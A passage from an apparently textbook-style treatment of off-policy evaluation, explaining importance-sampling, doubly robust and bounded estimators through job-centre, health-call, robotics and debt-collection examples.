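Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the general rule that the guaranteed limit on the error grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio at any step and H is the number of steps. The limit stays manageable over many steps only if C is very close to 1. If a new policy never raised the probability of any action by more than 5 per cent of its old level, its largest weight after ten steps would be at most 1.63, but few optimised policies stay that close to the old one.

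Differences between the policies can reduce accuracy more than the length of the sequence does. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 methods on eight simulated tasks. In one comparison, they started from a short task with similar policies and raised Cᴴ to the same level in two ways. Lengthening the task made estimates about ten times less accurate, while making the policies more different made them about a hundred times less accurate.

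A log can also make the variance of the weights look much smaller than it is. In one example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact variance rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16, 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. But an estimate from 100,000 simulated histories was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because almost all of the variance comes from histories so rare that none of them appeared in the sample. A standard error calculated from a log that lacks these histories will be too small for the same reason. The failure is easier to notice in other cases, such as *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), where the weights often grew too large for the computer to represent.

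Rare, enormous weights also distort comparisons between policies. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show that importance sampling can pick the worse of two policies more often than not. An unbiased estimate can do this because it may be too low in most logs and far too high in a few. If the coin-toss example is extended to twelve months and the log shrunk to 1,000 clients, 78 per cent of logs contain no history that agrees with the new policy throughout. In those logs the new policy's estimated value is exactly zero, so the old policy would win the comparison however good the new one was.

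### Weighting each outcome separately

If outcomes arrive along the way, an analyst can reduce the damage. A client's earnings in March can't depend on what the centre decides in June, so the March outcome needs only the ratios up to March. Precup and colleagues built the *per-decision* estimator on this idea:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ ρᵢₜ rᵢₜ,

where ρᵢₜ is the product of person i's ratios up to step t. It is unbiased, like the plain version. In the ten-month example, about 5,000 histories now contribute to the estimate for the first month, 2,500 to the second and 313 to the fifth. Only the tenth month still depends on about 10. The method doesn't help if the only outcome comes at the end, as with employment three years after a programme starts.

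Self-normalising works here too, but the analyst has to do it at each step. An early version from Precup and colleagues divided by the weights of all steps together, which in a fixed-length programme gives an average outcome per step instead of a total. The *consistent weighted per-decision* estimator normalises each step and then adds up the results:

V̂ = Σₜ ( Σᵢ ρᵢₜ rᵢₜ / Σᵢ ρᵢₜ ).

"Consistent" means the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, although it has some bias with any finite log. In tests by Voloshin and colleagues, a weighted per-decision estimator usually did best among the four basic weighting methods.

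*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) uses the consistent weighted form to compare rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a call from a health worker. Its log of seven weekly decisions was not well suited to the method, because health workers had called the mothers in a fixed order rather than at random, and there was only one history per mother. The paper's formula also normalises separately for each mother. With one history each, the weight cancels and leaves the recorded outcome, whatever the new policy would have done. The estimate depends on the policy only if the sums run over many people, as in the formula above.

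### Weighting by state instead of history

Whole-history weights treat two clients as different if their paths ever differed, even if they are now in the same situation. Jiang and Xie show how this wastes data, using a problem with two actions and only one possible situation. A modest log contains enough information to judge any policy in this problem, yet the amount of data importance sampling needs still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

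Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting single steps instead. The weight of a step is the usual ratio for the action multiplied by a ratio for the *state*, meaning the person's situation at that moment:

w(s, a) = [d_π(s) / d_π₀(s)] × [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)].

Here d_π(s) is the share of time people would spend in state s under the new policy, and d_π₀(s) is the share under the old one.

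Suppose each client of a job centre is either engaged or disengaged in any given month. The old programme contacted people at random half the time, and the new policy contacts everyone every month. In the log, clients were engaged in 50 per cent of months. No one has run the new policy, but the log shows that after a contact, 85 per cent of engaged clients stayed engaged the next month and 35 per cent of disengaged clients returned. Under the new policy, the only long-run share of engaged months consistent with these rates is 70 per cent, because 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.70. The weight of an engaged month with contact is therefore (0.7/0.5) × 2 = 2.8, and the weight of a disengaged month with contact is (0.3/0.5) × 2 = 1.2. The largest weight is 2.8 however long the programme runs, whereas weighting whole histories gives a largest weight of 1,024 after ten months.

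The analyst can find the shares by counting when there are only two states. When there are thousands, Liu and colleagues fit a function for the state ratio by adjusting it until the weighted flow of people into each state balances the weighted flow out.

The method avoids the exponential growth by adding assumptions that are hard to meet in social programmes. The recorded state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. In the example, a client who has just become disengaged must be as likely to return as one who has ignored six months of messages, which is hard to believe. Adding the number of ignored messages to the state would help, but each such addition leaves fewer records for each state. The old programme must also have produced every state that the new policy would lead to. If nobody has ever had ten consecutive months of contact, the log can't show whether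 that much contact changes how people respond. Finally, the fitted ratio can be wrong. In tests by Voloshin and colleagues, Liu's method beat ordinary weighting by a wide margin on long tasks with simple states, but did worse than some other methods when the state was an image.

Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that the number of histories needed can grow exponentially with their length when the log lacks the state and the old decisions depended on earlier events. In Jajoo's example, an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical in the records. The old policy often passes through gates that reset which corridor the agent is in. The new policy never uses a gate, so only histories without one are informative about its value, and these become rarer with every step. The old policy takes every action at least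 a sixth of the time and visits both corridors often, so routine coverage checks would not reveal the problem. Yet even the best possible estimator needs 43 histories at 4 steps and 143,982 at 24 steps to get within 0.125 of the true value nine times out of ten. When Jajoo recorded the corridor from the second step, four histories were enough at any length.

The example is a deliberate worst case, but caseworkers do act on what they remember of earlier meetings. So a programme that wants to evaluate long sequences later should record in detail the situation at each decision, which may help more than collecting a larger log.

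### A test on health calls in India

*Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) used importance sampling in Kilkari, an Indian government programme that sends weekly recorded health messages by phone to more than 10 million mothers. Kilkari picks the time of each call at random from seven two-hour slots. In a trial in two districts of Odisha, the researchers compared random timing with an algorithm that learns good times by pooling information across women. Women answered 46.3 per cent of the algorithm's calls and 44.8 per cent of the randomly timed ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

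The researchers also evaluated the simpler rule of calling each woman in the slot where she had answered most often during the first three weeks. Testing it live would have left fewer women in each group, so they estimated its value from the 25,109 calls made to the random group over the next two weeks. Calls in a woman's best slot were given a weight of 1/(1/7) = 7, and all other calls a weight of zero. The estimate was 0.436, below the random policy's 0.448. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that choosing a slot for each woman separately needs a longer learning period.

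That explanation is plausible. If calls were made at the same rate as in the last two weeks, each woman would have had about six during the learning period, fewer than one per slot. The log was also unusually clean because a computer chose the slots with known probabilities.

But the estimate doesn't establish that the rule is worse than random timing. If the calls were independent, the gap of 1.2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be chance. Repeated calls to the same woman are not independent, which would normally increase the uncertainty. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the difference was significant when they resampled the women, but they give no standard error. It is also hard to see why calling a woman at a time when she has answered before would be worse than calling at random.

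Kilkari's retries after missed calls create a further problem. If a woman doesn't answer, the system tries up to twice more within minutes, in the same slot, and then up to twice a day for three more days. The 25,109 calls include these retries. A policy that picks better times needs fewer retries, but the plain estimator divides by the number of calls made under the old policy. Suppose women answer 60 per cent of calls in their best slot and 40 per cent in any other, with up to three tries on a single day. Always using the best slot would give an answer rate of 0.60, but the plain estimator would give 0.49. Self-normalising would correct the error in this one-day example, but it wouldn't be enough with retries on later days, because which women still need a call on the second day depends on the slot used on the first.

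The estimate is still evidence against a large benefit. In the one-day example, random timing gives an answer rate of 0.42, so even the faulty estimate of 0.49 would have shown that the rule was better. To measure a small benefit, the researchers could have used only the first call for each weekly message. Each message would then have had one random choice and one outcome, but they would have had to discard roughly half the log.

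## Using the log to correct the simulator

Plain weighting doesn't use the simulator, even where it is accurate. An analyst can instead start from the simulator's score and use the log to estimate how far off that score is.

The simulator's own score is an example of the *direct method*, which estimates a policy's value from predicted outcomes alone. Write q̂(x, a) for the predicted outcome of action a for a person with circumstances x. The direct method averages the predictions for the actions that the target policy would take:

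V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a).

For the job centre's new policy this gives 0.55. The standard error is below 0.001, but it reflects only the mix of clients in the log, not the error in the predictions. Dudík and colleagues point out that people usually fit the outcome model before they know the target policy. As at the job centre, the model may then be accurate for actions the policy never takes but inaccurate for the ones it does take.

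### The correction measures the simulator's error

The *doubly robust* estimator adds a weighted average of the prediction errors in the log:

V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)).

Each difference rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is one real person's outcome minus the simulator's prediction. As in plain weighting, the weights make the average represent the target policy's actions. The added term therefore estimates the simulator's error under that policy, with the sign reversed.

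Among the 1,000 type A clients who got coaching, the simulator predicted that 600 would find a job, and 400 did. Among the 1,000 type B clients who got a letter, it predicted 500, and 450 did. The total shortfall is 250 jobs. Each client has a weight of 5, so the correction is −5 × 250 / 10,000 = −0.125. Adding this to the simulator's estimate of 0.55 gives a corrected estimate of 0.425. Its standard error is about 0.011, against 0.014 for plain weighting.

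The correction is worth reporting separately because it is more useful than a general accuracy score. Here, the simulator overrates this policy by between 10 and 15 percentage points, but it overrated the old policy by only 2.5.

### Why one good part is enough

Suppose the analyst's propensities π̂₀ may be wrong, and write q(x, a) for the true average outcome. For people with circumstances x, the doubly robust estimate then averages

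Σₐ π(a|x) { q̂(x, a) + [π₀(a|x) / π̂₀(a|x)] × [q(x, a) − q̂(x, a)] }.

Subtracting the true value, Σₐ π(a|x) q(x, a), leaves the bias:

Σₐ π(a|x) × [1 − π₀(a|x) / π̂₀(a|x)] × [q̂(x, a) − q(x, a)].

One bracket is the error in the propensities and the other is the error in the simulator. Because the errors are multiplied, the bias is zero if either is zero and small if both are small. The estimator is therefore consistent if either the propensities or the simulator is correct.

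For example, suppose the analyst believes that the centre coached 25 per cent of type A clients, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Plain weighting then gives 0.385, which makes the new policy look worse than the old one. The doubly robust estimate is 0.445, which is half as far from the true value of 0.425, even though the simulator overrates coaching for these clients by 20 points. With an accurate simulator, it would equal the true value despite the wrong propensity.

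Hidden confounding removes this protection. The algebra assumes that people who got an action in the log had the same average outcome that all similar people would have had if given it. In the version of the log with unrecorded motivation, 45 per cent of coached type A clients found work, but if every type A client were coached, 40 per cent would. If a simulator correctly predicted 40 per cent, the correction would move it to 45 per cent. So a large correction could mean that the simulator is wrong, the log is confounded, or both.

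### When a simulator makes the estimate more precise

Plain weighting is the doubly robust estimator with a prediction of zero for everyone, so a simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to reduce the variance. The true job rate for coached type A clients is 0.40, and any prediction between 0 and 0.80 gives a more precise estimate than predicting zero.

When the centre happened to coach 1,100 type A clients instead of 1,000, the plain estimate rose by 2 points. The doubly robust estimate would fall by only 1 point, because each extra client adds an average prediction error of −0.20 instead of an average outcome of 0.40.

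But the self-normalised estimator also has a standard error of 0.011, without using a simulator. Even a simulator with the exact job rate for each type of client would only match it, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from whether individual clients happen to find work, which can't be predicted from their type. So at the job centre, the simulator adds little precision once the analyst self-normalises.

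Robotics gives a clearer test of when simulation helps. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a robot arm on pick-and-place tasks with about 120 objects, and reproduced each real trial in a physics simulator. They estimated the real success score as

(average of all simulated scores) + (average of real minus simulated score over the paired trials).

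This has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator. The robot used the policy under evaluation in the real trials, so every weight is 1 and propensities are unnecessary. With enough extra simulations, the uncertainty depends mainly on how much the real-minus-simulated differences vary, so simulation helps if those differences vary less than the real scores do.

| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences |
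|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, tested on many | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| The same policy without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

In the test with a correlation of 0.70, the researchers needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to get a confidence interval of the same width. With the general-purpose policy on all four positions, they needed over 20 per cent fewer. When they left out the hardest position, simulation doubled the variance and did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

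The simulator was nearly as accurate on average in that last case, predicting a score of 0.93 when the real one was 0.98. But the robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little real variation to predict, and the simulator's own variation was unrelated to it. Because the correction corrects errors in the average, precision depends on how well the simulator predicts which cases will go well.

The variance of the differences is σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f, where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation. This variance is less than σ_Y² only if ρ is greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y). If the two standard deviations are equal, ρ has to be greater than 0.5.

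An analyst can weaken this requirement by multiplying the simulated scores by a factor below 1. The best factor gives a variance of σ_Y²(1 − ρ²), which is never higher than the variance without the simulator. But the analyst has to estimate that factor from the same few paired trials. Badithela and colleagues tested an existing method that estimates the factor this way, and its confidence intervals became less reliable as the number of simulations increased.

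Savings of this size will be hard to repeat with people. Suppose the job centre ran a trial of its new policy, using a simulator that had the exact job rate for each client type. The correlation between predictions and outcomes would be only 0.05, because rates of 0.40 and 0.45 barely help predict whether any one person finds a job. The simulator would therefore reduce the variance by only 0.3 per cent. A simulator can replace many real observations only if it has detailed information about individuals and their outcomes depend on that information.

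### Correcting a simulator over many decisions

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the estimator to policies that act on the same person repeatedly. Write sₜ for the person's situation at step t, and wₜ for the ratio π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) at that step alone. Leaving out any discounting of later outcomes, the estimate for one person is

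V̂ₜ = v̂(sₜ) + wₜ [ rₜ + V̂ₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The calculation starts at the last decision, after which V̂ is zero, and works backwards. Each step uses the single-decision doubly robust estimate, where the "outcome" is what happened at that step plus the corrected estimate for all later steps. The policy's estimated value is the first step's result, averaged over people.

The simulator has to supply two estimates. The first, q̂(s, a), is the total outcome expected if someone in situation s gets action a now and the *target* policy makes every later decision. The second, v̂(s), is the average of q̂(s, a) over the target policy's choice of action. To produce these estimates, the simulator must be able to start from any situation in the log, including one halfway through a programme. With 10,000 clients, ten monthly decisions each and two possible actions, there are 200,000 starting points.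 At 20 runs per starting point, the centre would need 4 million simulations, which could be expensive if a language model plays every client.

The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, provided the propensities are right and nobody used these records to build the simulator or choose the policy. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove all the variance. Jiang and Li split the variance at each step into parts that come from the old policy's random choice of action, chance in the outcome, chance in how the person's situation changes, and later steps. A good simulator shrinks only the part due to the choice of action.

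In the earlier example of ten monthly coin tosses, plain weighting had a standard error of about 21 percentage points. If nothing in the log predicts who will find work, a perfect simulator reduces that to 16. The error remains large because the few clients whose history matches the new policy still have a weight of 1,024, and whether each finds work is still a matter of chance.

Jiang and Li also describe a version that removes much of the variance due to changing situations. It uses the simulator's probabilities of people moving from one situation to the next, so errors in those probabilities make the estimate biased again. Their bound on the bias grows with the number of steps. If the simulated and true transition probabilities differ by up to 0.1 in total, and the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the bound after ten undiscounted steps is 1.0, which is too large to rule anything out. This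 version suits problems where the transitions are well understood, which is rarely true of people's lives.

### Relying on the simulator only where the log is thin

A few records with very large weights can dominate the correction, as they can with plain weighting. Several estimators reduce their influence by correcting the simulator's prediction less in those cases.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) introduced SWITCH, an estimator that uses a threshold, τ. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) describes a doubly robust version that corrects the simulator's prediction only for records whose weight is at or below τ and uses the uncorrected prediction for the rest. Setting τ to zero gives the direct method, and removing the limit gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

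Shrinkage estimators keep every correction but reduce the large ones. One version caps each weight w at λ. Another replaces w with λw / (w² + λ), which leaves small weights almost unchanged and pushes very large ones towards zero. *Continuous adaptive blending* mixes the simulator's prediction with the weighted real outcome. It uses only the weighted real outcome unless w is above a chosen limit M, in which case that outcome gets a share of M/w and the prediction makes up the rest.

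The table shows the results of these methods on the thinner version of the job centre's log, in which the centre coached only 2 per cent of type A clients. The true value is 0.425.

| Estimator | Typical estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.550 | below 0.001 |
| Doubly robust | 0.425 | 0.028 |
| SWITCH, threshold 25 | 0.525 | 0.008 |
| Shrinkage, weights capped at 25 | 0.475 | 0.015 |
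| Continuous adaptive blending, limit 25 | 0.475 | 0.019 |

SWITCH's estimate is precise but badly wrong because it relies on the simulator for coached type A clients, the group for which the simulator is least accurate. Its typical error would be smaller than the doubly robust estimator's only if the simulator were within about 5 points of the truth for that group.

The log can help with this choice. The 100 coached type A clients found work at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the simulator predicted, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is strong evidence against leaving the prediction uncorrected. The tuning rule proposed for SWITCH would also reject the threshold here, because it allows for the largest possible simulator error wherever the correction is missing. If the log had contained only five such clients, the evidence would have been too weak to decide, and the result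 would have depended mostly on an assumption about the simulator.

MAGIC, a method for sequences that Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill proposed in 2016, chooses between real outcomes and a model by time instead of by weight. It uses weighted real outcomes for the first few steps and a model for the rest, because weights grow with each step, making the log most informative about the early ones. It tries different switching points and blends the results to minimise the estimated error.

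### Other ways to combine simulated and real data

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, reweight the simulator's runs instead of correcting its predictions. They start from the state-based weights described earlier, which compare how often a situation and action would occur under the new policy with how often they occur in the log. They then split this ratio into two parts:

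The ratio of the new policy in reality to the log is the product of two other ratios:

[new policy in reality / log] = [new policy in the simulator / log] × [new policy in reality / new policy in the simulator].

The ratio of simulator to log can be large, but it is easy to estimate because samples of both are available. The ratio of reality to simulator is harder to estimate because nobody has run the new policy on real people, but it should be close to 1 if the simulator is good.

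In the earlier example of engaged and disengaged clients, monthly contact would keep clients engaged 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the figure in a simulator is 80 per cent. For an engaged month with contact, the ratio of simulator to log is (0.8/0.5) × 2 = 3.2, and the ratio of reality to simulator is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Their product is 2.8, the weight found before. To correct the simulator, the analyst multiplies its outcomes for engaged months by 0.875 and its outcomes for disengaged months by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

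On a real robot arm, this method's mean squared error was about 60 per cent below the simulator's. Three methods that used the log without the simulator did worse than the simulator alone. In four further tests, where a second simulator with altered settings stood in for reality, the method reduced the squared error at least 25-fold. The method became less accurate as the two simulators diverged, especially once the gap passed 60 per cent. Katdare and colleagues warn that it needs a log with good coverage and that its results vary a lot from run to run. For a social programme, the simulator would have to describe people with the same variables as the log, and a simulator that produces only free text doesn't do this.

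A simulator can also supply extra training data for the outcome model. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a phone game in which software showed players a hotel review and they decided whether to book. The software followed one of 12 strategies, such as always showing the best review. The researchers trained models on the choices of 210 people who had faced six of the strategies, then predicted the choices of 35 others who faced the remaining six.

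They then added simulated players who followed simple rules and gradually made better decisions. These players met strategies drawn from a pool of 1,179, far more than the human players had met. Training on both human and simulated data raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences that was among the best models they tried, from 82.6 to 83.6 per cent. In cases where differently initialised copies of the model had disagreed, accuracy rose from 53.7 to 60.8 per cent. Training on simulated data alone gave only 78.6 per cent. The extra data no longer helped when the researchers removed the simulated players' improvement over time, so the benefit depended on reproducing the improvement that real players show.

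Shapira and colleagues call their task off-policy evaluation, but they predict individual choices and don't estimate the value of a strategy. A model can predict 83 per cent of choices correctly and still give the wrong total number of bookings if its errors mostly go in one direction. Its predictions would be a better starting point for a doubly robust estimate, but the estimate would still need the correction.

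### Choosing an estimator

Li's benchmark of targeting under a budget provides the most relevant accuracy comparison. On the datasets with exactly known values, the typical error was 2.9 per cent of the value for the direct method, 3.0 per cent for the doubly robust estimator, 4.2 per cent for self-normalised weighting and 5.7 per cent for plain weighting. On data from randomised trials, the differences were too small to rank the methods.

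The direct method did well partly because Li fitted a flexible outcome model to the log. When Li replaced it with cruder models on a synthetic dataset, the direct method's error rose from 3.6 to 9.9 per cent, above plain weighting's 5.8. The doubly robust error rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. This reversal occurred in one of the three kinds of data Li tested, but a simulator built without the log could easily be worse than Li's crude models. Li recommends the doubly robust estimator when the outcome model is in doubt, and that estimator seems the right default for checking a simulator.

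Li also looked for a way to detect a bad outcome model in advance, but the model's error in predicting individual outcomes ranked failures no better than chance. The overall prediction error doesn't distinguish variation among people, which does little harm to an average, from a wrong model, which may do a lot. SWITCH remains largely untested in this benchmark, since no weight could exceed 50 and it gave exactly the same answer as the doubly robust estimator in 96.6 per cent of cases.

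Cief and colleagues propose using the log to choose an estimator. Their method repeatedly splits the log at random into two parts. It applies a candidate estimator to one part and an unbiased estimator, such as plain weighting, to the other, and records the squared difference between the two estimates. It picks the candidate with the lowest average difference after adding a penalty for results that vary between splits. The size of each part depends on how noisy the two estimators are.

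In tests on nine datasets, this procedure consistently avoided choosing the worst of three estimators: plain weighting, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator. It also worked when the estimator used as the yardstick was a poor choice for the task. When it chose both an estimator and settings such as the SWITCH threshold, it had about a tenth of the mean squared error of PAS-IF, an earlier selection method.

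These tests used exact propensities, though, and Cief and colleagues found that scoring candidates against a biased estimate favours those with a similar bias. Plain weighting is biased when the log is confounded, so cross-validation could favour an estimator with the same bias over an accurate simulator.

### When all the estimators agree and are wrong

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured how badly confounding affects the standard estimators. They simulated debt collection on a million loans at a time, so they could calculate each policy's true value. The collector chose among no contact, a text, an app message, a phone call and a home visit, and could offer a discount. In some runs, borrowers with hidden payment difficulties were more likely to get a visit and less likely to pay, so visits looked less effective in the log than they were.

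This hidden link made the doubly robust estimate for a policy of visiting everyone about 57 dollars per decision too low, or roughly a fifth of the policy's value. Without the link, the estimate had no detectable bias. With the link, its 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs in each of two simulated settings, compared with 17 or 18 without it. The error was almost the same with more flexible models that used more of the borrowers' recorded details.

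In a separate set of runs with varying confounding, five estimators agreed to within 0.3 dollars while underestimating the visit policy's value by as much as 121 dollars, or 44 per cent. Their agreement followed from the algebra, so it was not evidence that they were accurate. Prado and colleagues had sorted borrowers into 36 groups and counted how often each action occurred in each group. When propensities are counted this way, the doubly robust correction cancels the outcome model's predictions, and the doubly robust estimate is the same as plain weighting.

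The same thing happens at the job centre if the analyst estimates propensities by counting within each client type. The direct method adds the simulator's prediction of 0.60 5,000 times, once for each type A client, and the correction subtracts it 1,000 times with a weight of 5. These amounts cancel, so any other prediction would also give an estimate of 0.425. The simulator's accuracy therefore can't improve or worsen the estimate.

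Prado and colleagues confirmed this by giving the outcome model simulated outcomes for the visit policy. When those outcomes were exact, the direct method's error fell to less than a dollar. When they deliberately distorted the outcomes, the direct method overestimated the policy by more than 200 dollars. The distortion had almost no effect on the doubly robust estimate, whose error stayed at about 57 dollars.

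The confounding also changed which policy looked best. Visiting everyone collected the most simulated cash of the four policies in every run, before subtracting the cost of contacting borrowers. Without confounding, the doubly robust estimator picked this policy in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 8 of 20 in the other. With confounding, it picked the policy in one run in the first setting and none in the second. The researchers did not calibrate the simulated borrowers' behaviour to any real loan portfolio, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about actual debt collection.

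Estimates based only on randomised decisions showed no detectable bias, but their intervals were about three times as wide. They identified the best policy in only 4 to 7 of 20 confounded runs. The collector had randomised about 59,000 decisions, but spread them over 44 combinations of contact and discount, which left roughly 1,340 that matched the visit policy. An agency with a few candidate policies could randomise only among the actions those policies would take. With three actions, the same number of randomised decisions would give nearly 20,000 matches for each, and intervals about a quarter as wide.

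## Putting a bound on the estimate

Even if a new policy is no better than the old one, it will look better in many logs by chance. An agency therefore needs a *lower bound* as well as an estimate. A 95 per cent lower bound is calculated so that it exceeds the policy's true value in at most 5 per cent of logs.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this lower bound into a rule for deployment. The agency chooses a baseline and an acceptable error rate, and adopts the new policy only if the lower bound reaches the baseline. The obvious baseline is the current policy, since the agency can always keep it. A policy that fails this test may still be good, because the log may be too small to show it.

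### Four ways to calculate the bound

Write Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ for the weighted outcome of case i, X̄ for the average over n cases, and δ for the acceptable error rate. *Hoeffding's inequality* needs independent records and a known maximum b for the weighted outcomes, which can't be negative:

V ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

In the job centre's log, b is 5, so the bound is 0.425 − 0.061 = 0.364. This bound is cautious because it allows for the widest possible spread, with half of the weighted outcomes at 0 and half at 5. The actual variance is less than a third of what that spread would give.

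The *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the variance in the log, s², and adds a term to allow for error in that variance:

V ≥ X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

This gives 0.383. Both bounds hold for a log of any size, provided the propensities are right.

The *normal approximation* subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and gives 0.402. It assumes that the estimate would follow a bell curve across many logs, which is reasonable for 10,000 records with no weight above 5 but doubtful if a few records have enormous weights. The *bootstrap*, which doesn't assume a bell curve, draws 10,000 records from the log with replacement and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the value that 5 per cent of the results fall below, which here is also about 0.402.

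Thomas and colleagues compared methods for bounding an estimate on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution resembling weighted outcomes. A cautious bound related to the empirical Bernstein bound was never too high in 100,000 trials. The bound from a t-test, which is close to the normal approximation, was too high in fewer than 5 per cent of small samples, and the rate approached 5 per cent as the samples grew. The rate for a bootstrap with a correction for skew stayed near 5 per cent at all sample sizes. The t-test and the bootstrap have no guarantee, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that exact bounds can require prohibitive amounts of data.

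Replacing the minus signs in the formulas with plus signs gives upper bounds of 0.486, 0.467 and 0.448. Even the most conservative bound rules out the simulator's 0.55.

### Bounding the gain over the current policy

The old policy's value of 0.405 is itself an estimate from the same clients, so it is better to bound the difference directly. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, use the fact that the old policy produced the log, so its value is just the average outcome. The gain is then the average of

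Dᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − rᵢ = (wᵢ − 1) rᵢ.

At the job centre, 850 clients found work after the action that the new policy would have taken, and each counts as +4. Another 3,200 found work after the other action, and each counts as −1. Everyone else counts as zero. The total is 200, or 0.02 per client, which is a gain of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.30 points. Treating the estimated values of the new and existing policies as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.48 points.

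| Method | Lower bound on value | Lower bound on gain | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.364 | −4.1 points | 94,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.383 | −2.0 points | 35,000 |
| Normal approximation | 0.402 | −0.1 points | 11,400 |

The last column shows the log size at which the lower bound on a 2-point gain would reach zero in a typical sample. In about half of logs that size, the bound would still be below zero. For an 80 per cent chance that the bound reaches zero, using the normal approximation, the centre would need a log of about 26,000 clients.

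The lower bound also depends on the estimator. The normal lower bound on the gain is +0.4 points for the self-normalised estimate, which has a smaller standard error, and +0.3 for the doubly robust estimate. So the new policy's advantage is borderline. Analysts should choose the estimator in advance, because an analyst who tries all three and reports one that passes will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

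Bounding the gain for each type of client is more informative here. The estimated gain for type A is 8 points (standard error 1.7), and the estimated loss for type B is 4 points (standard error 1.9). *SNPL* (2025) describes bounds that hold jointly for several outcomes and policies, obtained by dividing the error rate among them. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent for each type, the normal approximation gives a gain of at least 4.6 points for type A and a loss of at least 0.2 points for type B. The log therefore provides enough evidence to conclude that the new policy would hurt type B, even though the overall result is unclear.

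An alternative policy coaches everyone of type A and leaves the treatment of type B unchanged. Its estimated gain is 4 points, with a lower bound of 2.6. Type B clients all have a weight of 1, so they contribute zero to the difference and add no noise. But this policy needs 9,000 coaching places instead of 5,000, and choosing it after seeing the results creates a selection bias that the bound does not account for.

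### Capping very large weights

Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds depend on the largest weight that could occur, even if it never does. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a treatment that most people get with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group gets with probability 1/1,000. The largest possible weight is then 1,000. If 20 of the job centre's clients belonged to such a group, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound would rise from 0.004 to 0.86, making the bound useless.

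*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) solves this by capping each weighted outcome at a threshold c and using c in place of b. If outcomes can't be negative, capping, like clipping, can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. A cap of 5 would bring the job centre's bound back to about 0.38. The threshold must be chosen without the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the log to choose it.

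They tested the method on a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The log contained 100,000 simulated runs of 20 steps each. The largest weighted outcome in the log was about 316, but more than a billion was possible. The average was 0.191, and the 95 per cent lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
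| Anderson, based on the whole distribution of observed values | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

Thomas and colleagues also used the method to compare advertising policies in a simulator fitted to records from a large company's website. The new policy earned about 0.086 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. With 2 million visitor histories, the lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. They thought such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million histories, the bound rose to 0.0803. A job centre can't collect that much data, unlike a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

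Capping also can't make up for a lack of relevant records. In the earlier example of ten monthly coin tosses, only about 10 of the 10,000 histories match the new policy. With so few matches, no threshold gives a lower bound above zero in a typical log.

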